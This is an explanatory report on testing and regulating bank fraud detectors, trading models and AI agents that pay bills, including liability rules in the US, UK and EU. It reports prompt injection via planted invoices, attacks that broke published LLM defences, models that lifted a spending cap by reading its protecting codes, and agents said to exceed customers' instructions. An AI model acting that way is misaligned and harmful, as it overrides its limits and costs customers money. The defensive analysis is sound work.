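Fraud and trading models have no widely used test with pass marks, so a bank has to design its own. It can give testers a realistic budget, such as 50 test cards and two weeks, and measure how much money they could have taken. The testers should change only what a customer can change. Otherwise, as *FraudBench* showed, they may report attacks that no real payment could carry out.

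The bank should repeat the test with attackers who know more. One team might see only which payments go through, a second might also have old payment data, and a third might know the model, its threshold and every defence. Few thieves know that much, although a former employee might. The third test matters because designers tend to check a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences against evasion by designing an attack for each one, even though the defences' inventors had tried to design such attacks themselves.

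A similar 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve defences for language models, including some against prompt injection. Attack success rates for most of them were originally reported as near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the Milan experiments, adversarial training also gave weaker protection against an attacker who knew the defence.

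A trading firm can test its model by planting false orders and news in a simulated market where other trading programs react to them. It should measure both its own loss and the attacker's profit, since an attack that costs more than it earns is less likely to happen. The test also has to include true news, or a model that ignores all news would pass. The results depend on how realistically the other programs behave.

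A successful test attack reveals a definite weakness and roughly how hard it is to exploit, but a failed one may mean either that the system is strong or that the testers are weak. To help tell which, the bank can give the same testers a version of the system with a known flaw and check whether they find it.

### Mathematical guarantees

A mathematical guarantee can cover every change within a stated range, including changes no tester thought of. For example, a hypothetical fraud detector adds up the points from three small decision trees and refuses any payment that scores 0.8 or more.

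| Question in the tree | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above £400? | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Is it between midnight and 6 a.m.? | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Is this the first payment to the recipient? | 0.6 | −0.4 |

A thief tries to send £480 to a new recipient at 2 a.m. The payment scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the detector refuses it. The thief can choose another amount and time but can't change the fact that the recipient is new. The lowest score within reach is therefore

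0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9,

which is still above the threshold. This proves that no choice of amount or time will get the payment through.

The proof depends on the assumption about the recipient. If the thief can collect the money through a shop that the customer has paid before, the lowest score falls to 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the payment goes through. By the same calculation, the detector also refuses every honest payment to a recipient the customer has not paid before.

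Real detectors may have hundreds of trees, and several may test the same feature. One tree might give its lowest score to amounts below £100 and another to amounts above £1,000. No payment can meet both conditions, so the sum of the lowest scores is lower than any real payment could score. If that sum is still above the threshold, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, software has to search for combinations of test results that a real payment could produce, which can take impractically long for a large model.

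For a neural network, software can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take if the inputs vary within a given range. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the software may fail to prove a guarantee that is in fact true. Randomised smoothing is an alternative that works for larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and uses the verdict that most copies receive. If a share *p* of the copies count as fraud, the verdict stays the same for any change smaller than

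σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 90%, the safe distance is about 0.32. The difficulty for a bank is that this distance treats all features alike, whereas a thief can change the amount freely and can't change last month's spending at all.

A proof that small changes to an input won't alter a fraud detector's verdict doesn't show that the verdict was right. If the detector already accepts a fraudulent transaction, the proof means it will also accept slightly changed versions of it. The proof also doesn't cover a server that skips the check or an employee who overrides it.

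### Red-team exercises on live banks

In a red-team exercise, hired testers attack the whole organisation the way criminals would. The European framework for this is TIBER-EU, which the ECB and national central banks published in 2018 and revised in 2025. Specialists first study which groups might attack the bank and how. The testers then use those groups' methods against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the exercise, so the exercise also tests whether other staff notice and respond. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank plans its repairs.

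At a bank that relies on automated decisions, testers could try, for example, to change fraud labels in the training data, raise an AI agent's spending cap or lower the threshold of a face check. This can reveal a route that no model test would find, such as a supplier's password that gives access to all three. It also shows how long it takes anyone to notice.

TIBER-EU has no pass mark, and an exercise tests only a few routes of attack. The testers must also avoid harming customers, so they may stop before the final step of a theft. Even if nobody got in during ten exercises, the true success rate could plausibly be up to 26%, by the statistics used for fake faces. An exercise is therefore useful mainly for the weaknesses it reveals, and a report that lists none deserves some suspicion.

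### Running a new model in parallel

Before letting a new model act, a bank can have it score live payments while the old model still makes the decisions. This shows whether the new model is fast enough, how it handles missing data and how many alerts it would produce. The payments on which the two models disagree are the most informative.

Suppose the old model refuses 6,000 of a million payments and the new one would refuse 5,000, with 4,000 in common.

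| Payments | Number | How the bank learns the truth | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model would refuse | 1,000 | The payments went through, and customers report frauds | 150 |
| Only the old model refused | 2,000 | The bank approves a random sample of similar payments | About 200 |

The new model would have caught 150 extra frauds and refused 850 extra honest payments. To judge the 2,000 payments that only the old model refused, the bank approved 100 similar ones as a test, and ten were fraudulent. This suggests that the new model would let through about 200 extra frauds and approve 1,800 extra honest payments.

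On these estimates, the new model misses 50 more frauds than the old one but refuses 950 fewer honest payments. However, ten frauds in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of 5% to 18%, or 100 to 350 frauds, so the bank can't yet tell which model catches more fraud.

Parallel running also can't show how thieves will react, since they gain nothing from studying a model that doesn't decide any payments. Testing a trading model this way has a similar problem, because its simulated orders don't move the price. The bank can then let the new model decide 1% of payments and compare the results with the rest. This exposes the model to real attackers while the possible loss is still small.

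### Monitoring for drift

Customers and criminals change their behaviour after the tests end. Banks watch for this drift by comparing recent inputs and scores with those from the time of testing. A common measure is the population stability index:

Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose small, medium and large payments used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, and now make up 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06. Many banks treat values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as serious, so this change wouldn't raise an alarm.

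The index is useful for finding broken data feeds and broad changes in spending, but it barely responds to changes in fraud. If fraud doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of payments and all the extra frauds are large payments, the share of payments that are large rises only from 20% to about 20.1%, and the index is less than 0.00001. Error rates are more informative, but a bank learns of many frauds only weeks later, when customers dispute the payments.

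Slow poisoning is even harder to notice, because the labels become unreliable. A bank can keep a fixed set of verified frauds out of the training data and run each new version of the model on it. If the model starts to accept frauds it used to catch, something has gone wrong, even if it performs well on recent labels. The bank can also send harmless test frauds through the live system every day. This checks the data feeds, the model and the staff who handle the alerts, but only for frauds the bank already knows about. An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it is allowed to switch the model off, as with the kill switches on trading systems.

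### An assurance case for an agent that pays bills

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a bank wants to offer an AI agent that reads customers' invoices and pays household bills of up to $500 each. The bank can argue that a tricked agent can't lose much money, since the tests described so far can't show that nobody will ever trick it.

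| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can't spend more than $500 a day | The payment service enforces the cap, and testers tried to exceed it |
| The customer or the bank notices a wrong payment and stops the agent within two days | Staff planted wrong payments and timed the response |
| Wrong payments therefore cost an account at most $1,000 | $500 × 2 days |

The limit on losses doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Even if a new kind of prompt injection succeeded every time, the loss would be at most $1,000 per account before somebody stopped the agent.

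The attack tests help estimate how often such a loss might occur. If none of 3,000 planted invoices misled the agent, the success rate for those kinds of attack is probably below 0.1%. A customer who receives 20 malicious invoices a year would then have at most about a 2% chance of a loss, or an expected loss of up to $20 a year. If an attacker finds a method the testers didn't try, the $20 estimate is no longer valid, but the $1,000 limit still applies.

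The first claim needs a more careful definition of a day. If the cap resets at midnight, a thief who starts late on Monday can take $500 that evening, $500 on Tuesday and $500 on Wednesday, for a total of $1,500 within 48 hours. A cap on any 24-hour period would limit the loss to $1,000.

The cap must also be a hard limit outside the model. The agent mustn't be able to read the codes that protect the cap, because models in the Cornell Tech and Yale experiment lifted a cap by reading such codes. Testers should also send several payments at once, since each might pass before the service has counted the others. The cap has to cover every way of spending. An agent with access to a second card can spend beyond the cap, and one that can sign contracts might commit the customer to two years of payments without spending anything today.

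The claim about detection is weaker, because it depends on people. If staff plant 60 wrong payments and somebody notices each one within two days, up to 5% of wrong payments could still take longer to notice. The test should include weekends, holidays and small amounts. A thief who takes $20 a day might escape notice for a year and steal $7,300. A thief who takes the full $500 a day would steal $15,000 in a month without detection.

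The argument for trusting the system depends less on detection if the bank suspends the agent every two days until the customer has reviewed the payment system's own list of payments in a separate app. Customers may approve the list without reading it, so a monthly cap on payments is a useful second limit.

Many accounts can also fail at once. If 100,000 customers use the agent and 0.1% of them are tricked independently, 100 customers lose at most $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. But all the agents may run on the same model and read invoices from the same electricity company. A faulty update or a single piece of planted text could then affect every account on the same day, raising the maximum loss to $100 million. The argument for one account would still be correct, but the bank might not be able to absorb the loss.

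The bank therefore needs a separate argument for the whole service. It can release each update to 1% of customers first, which limits the loss from a faulty version to $1 million. It can also cap the combined amount that all agents may send to new recipients, for example at $250,000 a day. If the bank detects the problem within two days, these payments could cost at most $500,000. An attacker could use up this allowance to block legitimate bill payments, so payments to recipients that a customer has already approved should continue under the caps on each account.

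## What do the rules require, and who bears the loss?

An assurance case like the one for the bill-paying agent is largely voluntary. The rules that bind banks, brokers and lock makers mostly require them to test and control their systems, without specifying how well the systems must perform. When the controls fail, separate rules on refunds and liability determine who pays.

### US guidance on bank models

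From 2011, US supervisors judged banks' models against guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice for conventional models, including machine-learning fraud detectors. A bank normally validates a model before its first use, then compares its output with what happened. Throughout the model's life, it should be challenged by experts who are objective and have enough influence to force a change. The bank should also consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions. The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Regulators expect the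 guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 is looser than its predecessor. It no longer calls for a review of each model at least once a year, and it doesn't explicitly require contingency plans for suppliers' models, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

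The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it probably would not cover Bank of America's filter for unemployment benefits, despite the harm the filter did.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old guidance, SR 11-7, suited language models badly, but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator. When several agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

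Defenders of the exclusion reply that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and that general risk-management expectations still apply (American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*). SR 26-2 supports the second point, because it tells banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for anything it leaves out. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) also argues that examiners have tools they can use now. The reply seems right about the law, but a bank can't determine from it how much testing of an agent would be enough.

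In April, the agencies said they would request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). As of early December, they don't appear to have published that request, which wouldn't create any rules. Examiners were already asking banks about AI by June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

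In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. It covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in payments, fraud detection and other ordinary banking. Examiners can rank a system by the consequences of a failure, its authority and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may count as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. This approach would cover a system like Bank of America's filter more easily than SR 26-2's definition of a model does. But the framework doesn't set enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

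State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own list of questions, documents and risk levels for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). How much any of this achieves depends on what examiners can do when a bank gives a bad answer. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

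### Limits on automated orders

Trading rules are firmer. The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) has applied since 2011 to brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital. Since 2018, an EU technical standard called RTS 6 has applied to investment firms that use trading algorithms.

| | US Market Access Rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
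| Checks before an order reaches the market | Total credit or capital limits, and checks for wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages |
| Stopping a faulty program | No kill switch specified | A kill switch for all unfilled orders, and an automatic stop after too many repeated trades |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Real-time alerts within five seconds |
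| Review | Yearly, with the chief executive's certification | Tests before use and a yearly self-assessment |
| Who must hold the controls | The broker with market access | The investment firm, even if it buys the software |

The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the US broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with limited exceptions. The broker can't just accept a customer's assurance that the customer's own program has limits. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, reports in its summary *Market Access Rule* that inspections have found brokers that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them, or let a trading venue set their limits. FINRA also expects temporary changes to limits to lapse, unlike the one Citigroup made to its price control.

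These duties apply however the software chooses its orders. EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a program automatically determines individual details of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). An investment firm would therefore be trading algorithmically if its language model sets the number of shares to buy.

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued its supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading to make national supervisors more consistent on pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing also touches on AI. It draws on a review that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. It isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

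Both sets of rules are designed to stop orders that are absurd or more than a firm can afford. If an agent acts on a false report and sells $10,000 of shares at the market price, the order could pass every check in the table.

### Lawmakers' questions about trading agents

It is less clear what a broker owes a private customer whose AI agent places the orders. On 23 June 2026, Representatives Foster and Sherman and five other members of the US House sent the SEC 13 questions on the subject (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC requires order limits, trade approvals or logs for such agents, and whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses an outside agent. They also asked what liability the AI's developer has, and when the developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Another question was whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents act on prompt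 injection or social media rumours.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. A blogger had found no public reply as of 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*), and none seems to have appeared since. Brokers that use AI themselves must still follow the ordinary rules (FINRA, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*), but that doesn't settle what happens when the customer supplies the agent.

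### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies its strictest requirements to a list of "high-risk" uses. Developers of listed systems must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the systems against attacks, including poisoning and evasion. Most systems that secure payments and doors aren't on the list.

The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except AI that detects financial fraud. It also includes systems that identify people remotely, but not systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a bank's comparison of a selfie with a passport is exempt. The Act's introductory text treats unlocking a device and gaining secure access to premises the same way, so an ordinary face lock should be exempt too. Trading programs and bill-paying agents aren't listed.

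A small change in how a system is used can end its exemption. A shop that scans every visitor for suspected thieves is identifying people rather than confirming who they claim to be. A bank whose system analysed callers' voices for signs of nervousness would be using emotion recognition, which is on the list. A bank's search for an applicant's face among earlier applicants is harder to classify, because the applicant takes the selfie willingly but may not expect the search.

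As a result, the Act doesn't require developers of fraud detectors to protect them against poisoning or evasion, even though these detectors face more determined attackers than most listed systems. A customer whose payment is refused by a detector can't use the Act's right to an explanation either, though data protection law may help. Extra paperwork for each update could slow a bank's response to a new kind of fraud. This is a reasonable argument for the fraud exception, but it better supports a fast procedure than having no security duty under the Act.

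The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. The delay does not affect exempt systems.

### Two EU laws on resilience

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. It has applied to banks, investment firms, payment companies and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, whether or not their software uses AI. A bank's management is responsible for technology risks and can't pass that responsibility to a supplier. Most firms must test the systems behind important functions at least once a year, and firms that supervisors select must also undergo a red-team exercise, normally every three years.

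A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must also keep a register of its technology suppliers and plan how to replace those that support important functions. European supervisors can directly oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and they named the first 19 in November 2025.

DORA may not treat evasion of a fraud detector as an incident. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems. A thief who gets well-chosen payments past a working detector may not have compromised anything in that sense, so a bank could lose money without having an incident to report.

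The Cyber Resilience Act is the main law for smart locks. It entered into force in December 2024, but most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require new smart door locks to have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale and to protect sensitive data, for example with encryption. Makers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act lists smart door locks as "important" products, so a maker that doesn't follow the relevant official standards will need an outside body to assess the lock. A company that seriously breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

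These requirements address the flaws in the locks that sent passwords unencrypted and the padlock that accepted firmware from anyone. They also require protection against unauthorised access, but don't limit how often a photo can open a door. Locks already on the market in December 2027 don't have to meet the design requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, so many weak locks will stay in use for years.

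### Who pays for a fraudulent payment?

The right to a refund depends on who ordered the payment. A payment is unauthorised if a thief makes it with a stolen card or login, but it is usually authorised if the customer sends the money, even if a fraudster lied to them about the reason.

| | A thief makes the payment | The customer is tricked into making it |
|---|---|---|
| US | The bank refunds it. After losing a card or code, the customer bears up to $50 if they report it within two business days and up to $500 if they are later. Losses can be unlimited if they ignore a statement for over 60 days | No general right to a refund |
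| UK | The bank refunds it, less up to £35 in some cases | The bank refunds up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 |
| EU | The bank refunds it, less up to €50 in some cases | No general right to a refund |

The US figures come from Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers. Credit card customers lose at most $50 to unauthorised payments. In the UK and the EU, customers can lose more if they were grossly negligent.

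These distinctions can produce odd results. Suppose a caller who pretends to work for a US bank persuades a customer to read out a login code, then uses it to take $2,000. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regards that transfer as unauthorised, so the bank has to refund it. If the caller instead persuades the customer to send the money themselves, the customer may get nothing.

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund customers who are tricked into transferring money. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The scheme covers bank transfers by consumers, very small businesses and small charities, but not card payments or transfers abroad. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Even under these rules, a theft like Fideuram's would not qualify, because the victim was a large company and the money went overseas.

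In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new payment services regulation that would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. Criminals committed this kind of helpdesk fraud through false ABN AMRO accounts. Someone who sends money to a fake investment adviser wouldn't get the same protection as the victim of a fake bank employee. Online platforms would also have to reimburse payment companies if they left fraudulent content up after being told about it.

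### When the customer's agent was deceived

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent their online banking password, and a planted invoice makes the agent send $500 to a thief. The customer didn't choose the recipient, but the thief never logged in to the account.

Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that US customers who share a password with an agent may therefore have to bear the loss. This reading is plausible, but the rule refers to a "person", and an agent isn't one. How a court would decide this seems to be an open question. The court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person, or find that the thief, not the agent,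 initiated the transfer.

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If an AI agent exceeds the limits the customer signed, the payment is probably unauthorised. If the agent pays a thief within those limits, the bank can cite the customer's signature as evidence of consent, and it is unclear whether the UK's refund scheme treats a deceived agent as a deceived customer.

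European law on licensed services that start payments on a customer's behalf could also work for AI agents. If one of these services starts an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds it first and then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. Under the same rule for agents, the customer would not have to prove whether the bank, the agent's provider or the model's developer made the mistake.

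A company that runs an AI agent can't easily avoid responsibility for what the agent does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A bank that lets its own agent pay bills should expect similar treatment.

According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting trading agents isn't financial advice, and it compares acting on their suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. Finder reports that Robinhood also describes the agents customers connect themselves as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. The comparison with a friend is weak, because a friend doesn't place the order. "Third-party" also seems less accurate for the agents Robinhood launched in September, which customers set up within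 its own service. However, the customer does choose the agent's task and limits.

Regulation E won't settle who bears the loss from a securities trade, since it excludes those trades. US brokers' contracts also usually send disputes to arbitration, where one decision doesn't bind the next, so the question may stay open for a long time.

Several large US banks have responded by restricting outside AI agents' access to customers' accounts. Citigroup doesn't let them log in or make transactions, though some services can still get read-only data, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America says its restrictions will last until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. JPMorgan is blocking agents while it builds its own protections. Officials privately welcomed the restrictions and thought the law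 might need clarifying.

The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash to an account that pays interest, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo pay no interest on $1.6 trillion in deposits. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. There is less evidence of actual harm. Axios reported that some agents had exceeded customers' instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

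### How liability changes spending on security

A bank gains from a security measure only if it would otherwise have paid for some of the losses. Let *K* be the yearly cost of a measure, *D* the losses it prevents and *s* the share of those losses the bank would have borne. The measure pays for itself when

*s* × *D* > *K*.

Suppose a check costs £3 million a year and prevents £5 million of fraud. A bank that refunds every victim in full gains £2 million from it. A bank that bears half the losses saves only £2.5 million, so it has a financial reason not to buy the check, even though its customers would benefit.

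The equal split in the UK scheme gives the receiving bank, which opened the criminals' account, a reason to prevent fraud. If its weak face checks let thieves open false accounts, it now has to pay half of each refund for money sent to those accounts.

Some historical evidence suggests that who bears the loss affects how well banks prevent fraud. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson compared disputes over cash machine withdrawals in the late twentieth century. American banks generally had to refund the customer unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could more often blame the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributed to carelessness among staff who knew that complaints would not succeed. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

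European payment rules also directly reward payment companies for keeping fraud low. A company can skip the usual second login factor for an online card payment if its analysis finds the risk low and its overall fraud rate is at most 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. Shops lose fewer sales when customers face fewer checks, so a better fraud detector makes a payment company more useful to them.

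AI suppliers often have much weaker incentives than banks to prevent losses. Contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker's article on the gaps in the revised guidance. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model and a faulty update costs it $100 million, a supplier with that cap would owe at most 0.2% of the loss. Insurance may not cover the rest, because US insurers have been able since January 2026 to use standard terms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank can negotiate a higher cap, but a small bank has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

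After a burglary, the household or its insurer usually bears the loss, and the lock maker may pay nothing. Some insurance policies require signs of forced entry, which a copied card doesn't leave. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and courts consider weak cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. But it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone whose bank account was emptied. Stolen belongings may not count as damaged property.

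Making banks refund more fraud victims gives them a reason to lower their threshold for refusing payments, which blocks more genuine payments by honest customers. Requiring banks to compensate customers who are wrongly refused or locked out would push the threshold back up and give banks a reason to improve their models.
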